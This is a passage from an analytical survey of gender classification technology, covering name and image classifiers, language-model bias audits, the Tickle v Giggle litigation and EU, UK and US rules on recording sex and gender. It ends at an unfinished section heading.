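Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals. They compared 19,924 scholars' descriptions of themselves with what the tools inferred from their names, whereas earlier tests had mostly compared the tools' guesses with guesses by other people. The most popular tool, genderize.io, got 4.6% of genders wrong overall. It was wrong about women 3.5 times as often as about men, and its error rate was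 far higher for some groups.

| Group | Share that genderize.io misgendered |
|---|---|
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender men | 8% |
| All transgender people | 57% |
| Nonbinary people | 100% |

The tool misgendered 57% of the 97 transgender scholars, or about 55 people. Of these, 92% (about 51) were also nonbinary, and the tool has no label for nonbinary people. It made about 4 errors among the other 46 transgender scholars, or roughly one in ten. The tool misgendered trans men much less often than the face classifiers of 2019 did, although the samples are too different for an exact comparison. A likely reason is that many people choose a new name when they transition, partly to tell others how to treat them.

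Chinese women are misclassified for a different reason. The masculine Mandarin name 张伟 and the feminine 张薇 both become "Zhang Wei" in the Latin alphabet. The correct label is available, but romanisation removes the information needed to choose it, so a larger list of romanised names wouldn't help. A tool that read the Chinese characters could tell the names apart, but English-language databases rarely contain them. Lockhart and colleagues warn that a study of discrimination against women by journal editors would go wrong if it relied on a tool that misclassifies nearly half of Chinese women as men.

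Tools that infer gender from names are still much less accurate for Chinese people. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) tested three of them on 11,999 people who finished marathons in 2025 and had reported their gender as female or male. Using names alone, NamSor labelled 95.2% correctly, genderize.io 92.0% and Gender API 91.3%. The three tools' error rates for Chinese nationals were between 23% and 28%, while NamSor's error rate for Europeans was below 0.5%.

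Sebo and colleagues reduced NamSor's error rate from 4.8% to 1.1% by keeping only labels with a confidence of at least 90%, but this left about a fifth of the runners without a label. If those runners are disproportionately Chinese, as the regional error rates suggest, dropping them makes the sample less representative.

Researchers still use these tools when they can't ask people their gender. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*, a 2026 dataset, infers researchers' genders from their names because a survey wasn't feasible at that scale. It states that the method does not recover gender identity.

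### Guessing the label with the person removed

Lockhart and colleagues knew exactly what their tools used, since the input was a name. A photograph contains thousands of possible cues, and you can't tell from a high score which ones a model uses. Meister, Zhao and colleagues investigated this in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) by removing most of the picture and training a new model on what was left.

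They used COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday photographs, and measured success by the AUC. To see what this means, pick one picture labelled "female" and one labelled "male" at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the first a higher "female" score than the second, so guessing would give 50% and a perfect model 100%. These are the results for COCO:

| What the model received | AUC |
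|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person, with the background blacked out | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's outline blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of which of 80 kinds of object were present | 75.4% |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0% |
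| The picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

The last row is the most surprising, because three numbers describing a picture's overall colour were enough to beat chance. Meister and colleagues think this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups of lighter-skinned people. Among poses, the model scored small figures in action as most male and larger figures standing still as most female. Skateboards and ties predicted "male", and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears predicted "female".

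They conclude that what a gender classifier predicts is "nearly incoherent", and that its output might mean something like "the gender expression of the person most likely to be holding an umbrella". The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Each row of the table comes from a separate model trained on one kind of altered picture, so the table shows which cues a model can use, not which ones it uses when given the whole picture. Blacking out the background lowered the AUC by only 0.7 points, so the person's appearance was nearly sufficient by itself. The conclusion is more convincing for pictures in which the person is tiny, hidden or facing away.

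Meister and colleagues took the gender labels for COCO from captions that people had written. Someone captioning a distant figure on a skateboard may have written "man" because of the skateboard. In that case the model has learned the caption writer's own rule rather than a spurious shortcut to the person's gender.

Some developers try to make a model fair by deleting whatever reveals gender. Meister and colleagues examined a method that learns which parts of a picture to remove, and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed belonged to the background. Deleting the signs of gender therefore meant deleting much of the scene, which is bad for software that is supposed to recognise objects.

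### Hair, make-up and skin

Face classifiers usually work on a cropped face, so surrounding objects such as skateboards affect them less. Muthukumar and colleagues looked for the facial features behind the high error rates for darker-skinned women. According to Rondina and colleagues, that study found that lip, eye and cheek shape, together with make-up, distinguished the genders better than skin or hair length did. Scheuerman and colleagues also report that neither skin type nor hair length predicted whether the classifiers were right.

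If so, the label "darker-skinned women" identifies who suffered from the errors in *Gender Shades* but not what caused them. The finding about hair is less settled, because Amazon's own documentation suggests that hairstyle matters, as do Quaresmini and Zanotti. Classifiers trained on different pictures may well rely on different cues.

Eye make-up might also help explain how Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues could classify more than 80% of each sex correctly from the eye region alone. But those pictures also show the eyebrows and the shape of the eye socket, and only an experiment that changes one of these features at a time could separate their effects.

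Single photographs can't show which features determine a classifier's label. In the Instagram collection, Microsoft's tagging system labelled a trans man with long wavy hair, winged eyeliner and red lipstick "woman", which would fit a simple rule about make-up, but it labelled a blonde trans woman in fuchsia lipstick "boy". The two people differ in too many ways to tell which feature led to the different labels.

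Still, most of the cues these studies found are what one would expect from West and Zimmerman's theory. Make-up, handbags and poses are things people wear, carry or do, rather than parts of their anatomy.

This fits the view of gender as a social process well, but doesn't prove it. Someone who believes that men are born with a stronger liking for sport would also expect to see more of them on grassy fields. Faces differ in shape as well as in make-up, and people could classify bare laser scans of heads fairly well. Photographers and the people who post pictures also decide who appears in close-up and who appears in action. Above all, a photograph can't show accountability, West and Zimmerman's main idea, because it can show that someone wore lipstick but not what would have happened if she hadn't.

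### Current image models

Researchers now often use general vision-language models for tasks that once needed a face classifier. *Beyond Content* used three of these models to judge pictures from image generators, and compared their answers with human answers on 500 of the pictures. When all three models agreed, they matched the human answer more than 93% of the time. Such models do very well on conventional male/female labels, so the error rates from 2018 and 2019 are a poor guide to their accuracy.

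Giving models more answers to choose from has made little difference. Girrbach and colleagues asked the model InternVL2-8B to classify 5,675,715 people in generated pictures as "female", "male", "nonbinary" or "unclear". It labelled 332 of them "nonbinary", or about one in 17,000. To check whether androgynous people were being labelled "unclear", the researchers looked through a sample of the pictures in which the model had identified nobody's gender. They found people who were blurred, far away or hidden by clothes and shadows, along with infants and non-human creatures. The model seems to have used "unclear" when it had too few cues, and "male" or "female" when the cues conflicted.

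Other tests examine what a model associates with each gender. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a model linked each of 220 photographs of faces to each of 150 phrases about work, from emotional and domestic labour to professional roles. They also shuffled the gender labels at random to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance, a sensible safeguard because some of the 150 phrases will look gendered by accident. The effect claimed in the title of *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) resembles the human habit of assuming "male" when cues are weak.

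Konavoor and colleagues divided faces by perceived binary gender, as *Gender Shades* did, which suits a test of stereotypes. But we can't learn from their test, or from the tests on generated pictures, whether newer models misgender trans people less often than the services of 2019 did. No one can exactly repeat the earlier audit of those services, because Scheuerman and colleagues destroyed their photographs afterwards to protect the people in them.

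### Language models and the words for gender

Language models don't work from images, so an audit has to test what they have learned about gender from text. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher based their audit, *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, on Butler's theory of performativity. They argued that most research on bias tests whether a model links "woman" with the wrong things, such as housework, but not what the model takes a woman to be.

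They gave 16 models the beginning of a sentence, "The person who has testosterone is", and calculated how likely each model was to continue with "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary" or one of three similar words. They repeated this with nine other sex characteristics, such as a uterus or XY chromosomes. Models split long words into pieces, so the probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces:

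P(nonbinary | context) = P(non | context) × P(bi | context, non) × P(nary | context, non, bi)

A long or rare word therefore tends to get a low probability whatever it means. To allow for this, the researchers also tested 47 randomly picked, unrelated nouns of 9 to 13 letters.

Most of the models associated "man" with male characteristics and "woman" with female ones, and larger models did so more strongly. Some models consistently gave the random nouns a higher probability than words such as "nonbinary" and "genderqueer". In a second test, the models completed sentences such as "The person who is transgender has" with one of 110 words for illnesses. Most of them associated transgender and nonbinary people with mental illness.

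A defender of binary sex would see nothing wrong with the first result, because most people with a uterus are women and a model that predicts text well should reflect that. This defense is weaker for testosterone, which women's bodies also produce, and it doesn't apply to the other results. A model can represent the usual link between anatomy and gender without treating "nonbinary" as a less likely description of a person than a random noun. The result about size also gives reason to doubt that bigger models will solve the problem, because a model that imitates its training text more closely will imitate these associations too.

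The 16 models came from the Llama, Mistral, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT families, and are not the systems people use in late 2026. Finishing a sentence is also different from answering a user, and companies train chatbots further to change their answers. The audit shows what those models learned from their training text, which may or may not appear in conversations with newer models.

### Chatbots that perform a gender

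*A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) took up the same theory and tested newer models in conversation. In October 2026, 1,060 US adults each had up to five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Before each chat, the researchers instructed the model to perform one of seven levels of gender, from 0 ("very masculine") to 6 ("very feminine"), without telling it how. Participants knew they were talking to an AI and rated its gender on the same scale afterwards.

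People's ratings followed the instructions, although they found the extremes milder than the instructions implied. Models playing feminine parts wrote longer messages, with words like "aww" and "sweetie", while those playing masculine parts were brief and direct. One participant described a very masculine partner as a "gym bro". When models were instructed to be "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, slightly to the masculine side of the midpoint of 3. Because these models were told to be neutral, we can't infer from this small lean how they come across by default.

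Participants took gender cues from the topic of conversation as well as the style. One rated a model "slightly masculine", though it had been instructed to be very feminine, because she or he thought its knowledge of mixed martial arts made it sound "like my husband or brother". Another participant counted football as a masculine cue, then remembered that she had watched a game the day before.

The experiment is unusually close to what Kessler and McKenna called gender attribution. Participants knew that the chatbots had no body or gender identity, yet they could still rate a gender from a few minutes of text and give reasons for it. Because the form required a rating, the experiment can't show that they would have thought about gender unprompted, but it does show that the models had learned conventions that their users recognised. A chatbot's performance can't show where those conventions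 came from among people, or how much biology contributed to them. The scale also didn't suit everyone, and one participant explained that their rating applied only "if we're talking specifically Man/Woman".

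## Interviews, a court case, and decisions by companies and lawmakers

An audit can count the people a classifier misgenders, but it can't show how much they mind or what happens to them next. Evidence on both comes from researchers' interviews and from a case that a trans woman took to court in Australia.

### Thirteen trans people on machines that guess gender

Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, interviewed 13 transgender people by phone, three of whom worked in technology. The researchers described uses of gender classifiers in marketing, security and robots, and asked participants to imagine the software getting their gender right or wrong. *Gender is personal* (2018), the same team's article for general readers, describes a recent example from a Norwegian pizzeria, where an advertising screen showed salad to women and meat to men.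 This became public when the software crashed and the screen displayed its code.

All 13 interviewees thought that misgendering by a machine could do harm. Seven expected it to be worse than misgendering by a person, three expected it to be the same, and three expected it to be better.

Some of the seven pointed out that you can correct a person. Others thought a computer's judgment would carry more weight. One trans man said it would feel like "a more precise mathematical analysis of me" than a stranger's guess. The three who saw no difference reasoned that people design the machines anyway. One of those who would mind less, a trans woman who worked in technology, said she would think "Oh, this machine is stupid" and blame the designers.

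Much of this disagreement is about how much authority a computer has. A classifier trained on the votes of three Mechanical Turk workers doesn't deserve the authority that the trans man feared. But a security guard might also believe the classifier, and then a mistake would have consequences whatever the person being labelled thought of the software.

None of the 13 interviewees could think of a benefit to the people such a system labels. One imagined cameras at toilet doors that would keep trans people out, and another feared a government register. A third thought that adding more gender categories wouldn't help, because nobody can tell a person's gender from their appearance. Hamidi and colleagues recommended that designers leave gender out where they don't need it, rather than calling for a complete ban. Where designers do need it, the recommendation was to tell people that the system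 uses gender, let them opt out and let them define their own gender.

The study didn't put participants in front of a classifier, so they were predicting how they would feel. They had also volunteered through Facebook groups, personal contacts and flyers in trans community centres. Even in a random sample, seven out of 13 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 81%. Interviews with 13 people can show that a reaction exists and what reasons people give for it, but not how common it is. They are even weaker evidence that trans people have no use for the technology, because a few counterexamples would refute that claim.

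### Trans people who use classifiers on themselves

*Exploring a Makeup Support System for Transgender Passing* (2021) describes ways gender classifiers may help transgender people. Toby Chong and colleagues interviewed 15 transgender people in Tokyo, six of whom had already used gender classifiers to check how others might see them. The team had designed a virtual make-up tool that used a classifier to help people pass. They concluded that such a tool could be useful under strict conditions, including voluntary and private use.

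The six had found a benefit that the American participants hadn't thought of, but unlike a customer in front of a hidden camera, they chose when to take the test, were the only ones who saw the answer, and could ignore it. The alternatives have drawbacks too. A friend may be too kind to be honest, and a trans person who tries out a new look on strangers risks abuse if it fails.

A classifier's score is still an uncertain guide to how people on a street in Tokyo will react, because the classifier's training labels may come from another country and a photograph leaves out the person's voice and movements. People who adjust their make-up until the score rises are also learning the classifier's standard of femininity. Two participants in the American study had worried that trans people would start judging themselves by the machine's standards.

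The sample is again small. A make-up tool for passing mostly suits people who want to pass, and a scale from "male" to "female" would not give Sam a useful target.

### Describing photographs to blind people

Blind people have a different reason to want software that comments on gender. They browse the web with screen readers, programs that read text aloud, which can describe a photograph only if a person or software has written a description. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021), which compares Facebook's policy on such descriptions with the practice of museums, sets this need against the objections to sorting people by gender and race. Abigale Stangl, who has studied what blind people want from descriptions, told Microsoft that their preferences depend on where they find the picture. They might want to know the setting of a news photograph, but on a dating site they might want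 details such as the person's perceived gender.

In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users, of whom 11 were not cisgender and 17 were people of colour. These participants could therefore speak both as readers of descriptions and as people whom others might describe wrongly.

As readers, nineteen participants wanted to know what people looked like when the conversation was about race, gender or disability. A Black DeafBlind man, whom the researchers call Blue, had argued online with an activist who told him he was talking to her in a typically male way. He hadn't known that she was a woman. Without descriptions, participants guessed from voices and turns of phrase, and some were uncomfortable relying on stereotypes to do so.

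As people in photographs, the participants had reasons to be careful. Thirteen said that other people's wrong assumptions about their race or gender had affected them badly. Misgendering seems to have hurt more than mistakes about race, since the 13 included nine of the 11 trans and nonbinary participants but only four of the 17 people of colour.

To reconcile the two interests, 24 of the 25 participants agreed that describers who don't know how someone identifies should describe what is visible and leave out the identity. A description of Sam would mention short hair, a suit jacket and eye make-up, and the reader could draw a conclusion or not, as a sighted person would. Two participants objected that this withholds information from blind readers. They thought a sighted describer who has assumed that Sam is a man should say so. Some trans participants wanted descriptions to state their gender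 correctly, which a list of clothes can't do. One suggestion was for social networks to add the pronouns from people's profiles to the descriptions, if those people opted in.

The participants stopped agreeing when the conversation turned to AI. Some had used Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that guesses the age and gender of people in photographs. It sometimes described Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, as "a 35-year-old woman looking happy" and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. Others treated the guesses as a party game. When asked about future software that would describe people's race, gender and disabilities, six participants wanted companies to release it despite the risk of bias. Nine wanted companies to fix the problems first, and ten doubted that it was appropriate at all.

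One of those in favour said, "I favor something rather than nothing." A participant who wanted companies to wait expected to have to correct the gender on every photo they uploaded. Another said an automatic description is a blind person's first impression of a picture, so a wrong one takes effort to unlearn. Twenty-four participants thought people should be able to decide whether software analyses their pictures.

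Bennett and colleagues recruited through leaders of activist groups, and they acknowledge that their participants probably knew more about AI bias than most blind people. All but one were between 20 and 42, although sight loss is most common in old age. A broader sample could therefore split quite differently over AI. The finding that participants preferred visible details is a little more convincing, because people who disagreed about releasing the software shared that preference.

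### Airport body scanners

Airline passengers have less choice than the people in these studies, who could mostly put down the phone or close the app. In *Design Justice* (2020), the researcher and designer Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans, describes going through a body scanner at Detroit's airport. Before each scan, a security officer looked at the passenger and pressed a button for male or female. The scanner compared the passenger's body with a model for that sex and highlighted any part that didn't fit, so that officers could search it.

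The machine flagged Costanza-Chock whichever button the officer pressed, highlighting the groin for "female" and the chest for "male". It could measure Costanza-Chock's body perfectly and still raise an alarm, because the error lay in the assumption that bodies come in two shapes and that an officer can tell from a passenger's clothes which shape they have.

This is one person's account, but it describes how the machine worked, and anyone whose body combined those features would have set it off. It can't show how many passengers had this trouble.

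In March 2022 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) announced new scanner software that no longer needed the officer to choose a sex, and later began installing it. The agency expected fewer false alarms and fewer searches. So the label had not been necessary for finding hidden objects. Officers still search some passengers by hand after an alarm. According to internal documents that the Associated Press described in 2025, the TSA now decides which officer does the search based on the biological sex of both the passenger and the officer.

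### How Giggle checked its users

*Tickle v Giggle*, the Australian case about a women-only app, involved a gender classifier. The trial judgment, *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (Bromwich, 2024), describes in detail how the app checked its users.

Sall Grover had the idea for the app after therapy for sexual abuse taught her the value of a support network. She wanted "a refuge away from men", where women could find work and flatmates, meet friends, date other women and ask for advice. Men would not be there to harass or stalk them, or to send them pictures of their genitals. Her father learned to develop an app so he could help.

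She had reason to expect that men would try to get in. Soon after a test version came out in February 2020, it received more than 5,000 applications from people she judged to be male from their selfies. She said similar waves followed about every three weeks. Several men created profiles before the screening software was in place, and many of the unwelcome users posted messages such as "Kill TERFs". "TERF" is a hostile term for a feminist who excludes trans women.

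The software, made by a company called Kairos, labelled faces as male or female. Grover told the court she hadn't thought it controversial, because it was "the digital equivalent of what human beings do every day". She had taken the word "gender" in the product's description to mean biological sex. She also said that at the time she had no idea anyone could consider males to be women. That is hard to reconcile with her blog post of July 2020, in which she recalled arguing in the early days for admitting "transitioned" trans women. By her account, her company decided in about June 2020 to admit no trans women. At the trial she said she regarded all trans women as male, and the judge accepted that she sincerely believed this.

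To join, a user gave a phone number and took a selfie. If Kairos's software labelled the face female, the user got in. The judgment describes the software as "purportedly" 94% accurate and reports that Grover chose this level herself, so that women with poor photographs could get in while most men could not. The 94% was probably the confidence score that a face had to reach, since customers can set that threshold but not a classifier's accuracy.

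Even a classifier that really was 94% accurate wouldn't have kept men off the app. Suppose 1,000 women and 5,000 men apply during one of the waves, and the software labels 94% of each group correctly. It admits 940 women and 300 men, so almost a quarter of the new members are men. Grover, her mother and a friend therefore looked through the selfies of people the software had admitted and blocked anyone who looked male to them. The judge thought Grover did most of this herself.

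Nobody checked the rejections in the same way. The app told rejected users to try again but didn't notify the company. Grover said users could email to have their photograph reviewed, but that her team deleted or never read many emails because so much of the mail was abusive. The judgment gives no figure for how many women the software rejected, and the company doesn't seem to have had one.

### The removal of Roxanne Tickle

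Roxanne Tickle had lived as a woman since about 2017. She took hormones, had genital surgery in 2019, and in September 2020 received a Queensland birth certificate that recorded her as female. She joined Giggle in February 2021, when the software accepted her selfie. Over the next few months she opened the app occasionally, found few people to connect with, and lost interest.

Sometime between July and September, Tickle noticed that she could read other people's posts but no longer write any. She emailed Grover in October. Grover apologised, asked for her phone number and promised to look into it personally, but did not answer six further emails. When Tickle called and texted, Grover looked up the number, saw the selfie and told her father that a man who had been removed from the app was calling her. Grover said she felt scared and harassed. The judge had little patience with Grover's claim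 not to know how Tickle had got her mobile number, since it was in Grover's own email signature.

Grover couldn't remember removing Tickle. As many as 5,000 people a day had been trying to join, so the judge thought she had probably fallen behind and not reached February's selfies until about September. He concluded that she saw Tickle's selfie, took her for a man in a "quick or reflexive decision" and blocked her. Tickle's profile didn't mention that she was trans. The two had argued politely on Twitter that January about trans women at a women's swimming baths in Sydney, but Grover said she hadn't connected that exchange with Tickle's profile.

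The software and the founder gave opposite answers about the same photograph. Whether each answer was right depends on which fact we compare it with.

| Fact about Tickle | Value | Software: "female" | Grover: "male" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded at birth | Male | Wrong | Right |
| Sex on her birth certificate in 2021 | Female | Right | Wrong |
| Gender identity | Woman | Right | Wrong |

Grover wanted to know people's sex at birth, and by that standard she corrected the software's error. But a selfie doesn't show sex at birth, so she relied on appearance, as the software had. She would presumably have blocked a cisgender woman with a similar face too. One photograph can't show whether Grover or the software was generally more accurate, even about sex at birth.

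Asking for documents wouldn't have enforced her rule either, since Tickle's birth certificate said "female". Tickle was rejected for how she looked despite her certificate, whereas the job applicant's birth certificate seemed to be what ended interviews. Many trans women look like other women, so a rule based on sex at birth is hardest to apply by eye to the people it is most meant to exclude.

### Three courts

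Australia's Sex Discrimination Act forbids service providers from discriminating on the ground of gender identity. Discrimination is direct if the reason for it is a person's gender identity or a characteristic that goes with it. It is indirect if someone imposes a condition that disadvantages people of a certain gender identity.

In August 2024 Bromwich rejected the claim of direct discrimination, because Tickle had not proved that Grover knew she was trans. He upheld the claim of indirect discrimination, because users had to look like cisgender women in their photographs to stay on the app, and this condition disadvantaged trans women whether or not Grover knew who they were. He awarded Tickle 10,000 Australian dollars but didn't order an apology, because it would inevitably have been insincere.

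Grover's main defence was that the app was a "special measure", which the Act allows in order to achieve real equality between women and men. The judge thought this defence might well have defeated a claim by a cisgender man, but he ruled that a measure to promote equality between the sexes doesn't excuse discrimination on a different ground. Grover's side also submitted reports by Colin Wright and Kathleen Stock, who both defend a binary definition of sex, but the judge found that none of the expert evidence helped her case.

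Both sides appealed, and on 15 May 2026 three judges of the same court went further than the first ruling. They found that Grover and her company had directly discriminated against Tickle twice, by removing her and by refusing to let her back in, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026). The Act's definition of gender identity includes gender-related appearance, and Grover and her company had acted on Tickle's appearance in the selfie. The judges doubled the damages to 20,000 dollars, partly because of Grover's later conduct.

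This reading of the Act comes close to what West and Zimmerman call accountability. Tickle lost her place because an observer decided that her face didn't look enough like a woman's, and in the court's view that was discrimination in itself. The judges ruled on a person's decision, but an app that left the same decision entirely to software would probably be no legally safer, at least on the 2024 reasoning, because it would still require users to look like cisgender women.

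The ruling doesn't mean that every women-only service in Australia must admit trans women. The Federal Court stressed that Grover had not relied on any of the Act's general exemptions, and that organisations can also apply for their own exemption. It added that judges can't act on their own view of whether a law is desirable.

On 10 September 2026 the High Court, Australia's highest, refused to hear a further appeal. It found "no reason to doubt" the lower court's reading of the rules on special measures, according to Watson (2026) in *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*. Nieuwoudt (2026), in *High Court Rejects Sall Grover's Final Appeal In Giggle v Tickle*, reported that the campaign group Equality Australia called the decision a major win and that Lyle Shelton of the Family First party was outraged. Grover told supporters that she would never stop fighting,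 according to Human Events' *Giggle for Girls denied appeal with Australian High Court* (2026). She had taken the app offline in August 2022 and said at the trial that she would not reopen it unless she could lawfully exclude everyone she considers male.

### What companies stopped selling

Some large companies had by then stopped offering the kind of label that Giggle relied on. In February 2020 Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would start tagging people in pictures as "person" instead of "man" or "woman". It explained that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance, and cited its principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias.

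Google's reason is sound for gender identity but less convincing for perceived gender. The company could have renamed the tags, as some dataset builders have done, but customers might still have used them as if they recorded identity.

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its Face service that infer gender, age, emotional state and several other attributes. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft made an exception for accessibility and kept the features for Seeing AI, the app that gave inconsistent answers about whether Creo was a happy woman or a happy man. Gender guesses therefore remained available to blind and low-vision users, who were divided about them.

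When Google and Microsoft withdrew their gender labels, they removed a convenient product and their apparent endorsement of it, but developers can still get such labels. Amazon still sells them, and Clarifai still offered them when Rondina and colleagues tested its service. Developers can also produce their own, for example by giving CLIP a picture and two phrases.

### European rules on classifying and recording gender

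The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the term "biometric categorisation" for software that assigns people to categories based on their faces, bodies or voices. It mentions sex as one possible category. The Act treats such software in three ways, depending on what it infers and how people use it.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include sex or gender, so a gender classifier is legal unless it breaks another rule.

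A longer list covers "high-risk" systems, whose makers must assess risks, document their data and allow for human oversight. It includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" attributes. Sex is a protected attribute in EU discrimination law, which suggests that gender classifiers belong on the list. But a company could argue that its classifier isn't high-risk, because the Act's introductory text explains the phrase by referring to the special categories in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which don't include sex or gender. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

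Organisations that use biometric categorisation must also tell the people exposed to it, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for this duty to apply. Under this rule, the pizzeria would have to tell customers that its screen was categorising them, instead of leaving them to find out from a crash. The Act exempts features that are a minor and technically necessary part of another service, and gives the example of filters that let shoppers preview a product on their own face. A virtual make-up tool might qualify for this exemption.

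Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice in 2025 concern gender labels that people supply themselves. In *Mousse*, decided on 9 January, a French association challenged the railway company SNCF Connect, which made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. The company said it needed the title to address customers properly. The court answered that a polite form of address doesn't have to depend on a customer's presumed gender, so the title wasn't essential to selling a train ticket. The company also mentioned night trains with carriages for one gender, but the court found that this couldn't justify collecting the title from everyone, including people who travel by day.

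*Deldits*, decided on 13 March, concerned an Iranian refugee in Hungary, a trans man whom the asylum authority had registered as female. He asked the authority to correct the entry under the GDPR, which gives people a right to accurate data about themselves. The authority refused because he hadn't proved he had undergone surgery. The court ruled that a state may ask for reasonable evidence of gender identity but may not demand surgery, and that it can't refuse a correction just because it has no procedure for legally changing gender.

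The court also held that whether an entry is accurate depends on why the authority collected it. If the register was meant to identify people, the entry should presumably record the gender the man lived in, not the one recorded at his birth. A gender classifier's accuracy likewise depends on what its labels are for. According to *Mousse*, an organisation shouldn't collect the entry if it has no good purpose for it.

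### Laws that define sex biologically

Courts and governments elsewhere have chosen a single definition. On 16 April 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled in *For Women Scotland* that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex. The case began with a Scottish law to put more women on the boards of public bodies. The Scottish government had counted trans women as women if they held a certificate that changed their legal sex. The judges unanimously held that such a certificate doesn't change a person's sex under the Act, because the Act would otherwise become incoherent, for example in its rules on pregnancy.

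A British version of Giggle would have a stronger defence than the Australian one, because the Equality Act allows women-only services in some circumstances and "women" in those rules now means biological women. The company would still have to show that excluding others was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The ruling wouldn't have made Kairos's software more suitable for the job, because a selfie shows appearance rather than biological sex.

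Under the ruling, trans people keep their separate protection against discrimination for being trans. A trans woman can also claim sex discrimination if, for instance, an employer pays her less because he perceives her as a woman. A court applying the Act may therefore have to consider her biological sex in a case about access to a women's service and her perceived sex in a case about pay.

US President Trump signed an executive order on 20 January 2025 that defines sex for the federal government as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female". The order describes a female as someone who belongs, from conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell, which is close to Byrne's definition. In November 2025 the US Supreme Court let the government apply the policy to passports while a legal challenge continued.

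The order binds federal agencies and doesn't regulate the output of private companies' classifiers. Federal forms that ask for a person's sex must offer "male" and "female" and may not ask about gender identity, so they can't use the two-step method. An agency that follows the order can still count women and men by the order's definition, but it can't use the same forms to find out whether trans people earn less than others or are in worse health.

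## Whether to infer gender at all, and what to record instead

A bank that doesn't know which of its borrowers are women can't tell whether it charges women more. US law has often kept lenders from knowing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally limited what they could ask, so that they couldn't use the answers to discriminate. Dong and Wang add that many people would rather not give such details to large institutions they don't trust.

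If a bank's records don't include borrowers' gender, an analyst can guess it from names or photographs, but the guesses then replace what the borrowers would have said about themselves. Guesses limited to "male" and "female" will be wrong for some trans men and women and for every nonbinary person. If the analyst refuses to guess, the bank misgenders nobody, but any discrimination against women stays hidden.

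### Keyes's argument against gender classifiers

Keyes accepts that researchers have tried to fix gender classifiers by adding trans people to the training data and that, strictly speaking, it worked. Keyes still objects that a classifier assigns gender from outside, whereas trans people's own knowledge of their gender takes priority over what others assigned to them. Keyes therefore calls it "a contradiction in terms" to want a trans-inclusive system for "non-consensually defining" people's gender.

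This follows if gender is an identity over which people have authority, as Bettcher and Woollard argue in different ways. But the words "non-consensually" and "defining" narrow the claim. The trans people in Tokyo who ran classifiers on their own photographs had consented. And an auditor who notes that recruiters would probably take an applicant for a woman isn't defining the applicant's gender, although someone who later finds the spreadsheet may think the note does.

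Keyes also considers the reply that all software makes mistakes and that trans people are a small part of the population. Keyes answers that mistakes falling mostly on one group are discrimination, and that this group already bears the errors of most other systems. This is a strong argument against using inferred labels to decide who may enter a changing room. It is weaker against using them for a company-wide pay statistic, which a few wrong labels would hardly change. The statistic isn't used to make decisions about individuals, though trans employees would still be invisible in it.

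### Legitimacy and validity

Dong and Wang agree with Keyes that inferring people's gender is wrong, but they defend some uses of it by separating legitimacy from validity.

Legitimacy concerns whether a prediction should have any authority over how people treat someone. Dong and Wang call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, which includes getting others to recognise it. Legitimacy differs from validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. If an oppressive state accurately identified members of a minority to mistreat them, its classifier might be valid but would have no legitimate authority.

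By this standard, Dong and Wang consider every gender prediction illegitimate to some degree, because even a correct guess treats gender as something an outsider can work out, relies on norms about how women and men look, and forces people into whatever labels the designer chose. However, they don't rule out ever using one. They borrow the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that overriding a right always needs a justification but violates the right only if there isn't one.

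The conclusion about legitimacy depends largely on the premise that people should determine their own gender. Dong and Wang state this premise as a commitment to trans inclusion and don't try to prove it, so Byrne or Stock could reject the conclusion and still accept what Dong and Wang write about validity. The standard is also rather broad. It covers an audit whose labels one analyst sees for an afternoon and then deletes, which restricts people far less than a camera at a toilet door.

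Dong and Wang call any inference of gender "gender prediction." They call it "gender imputation" only if someone uses it to audit or describe an existing process, and draws conclusions about groups or structures rather than individuals. The same software can be used for either purpose. For example, researchers studying inequality in health care developed a well-known method that infers race from surnames and addresses, but an advertiser could use the same method to target individuals.

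Labels can also remain in use after the purpose that justified them has ended. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) describes how two researchers studying gender in language technology published male/female labels beside the names of the field's authors. Other researchers still use such data, which misgender some scientists and list some under names they gave up when they transitioned.

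### Serano's two kinds of sexism

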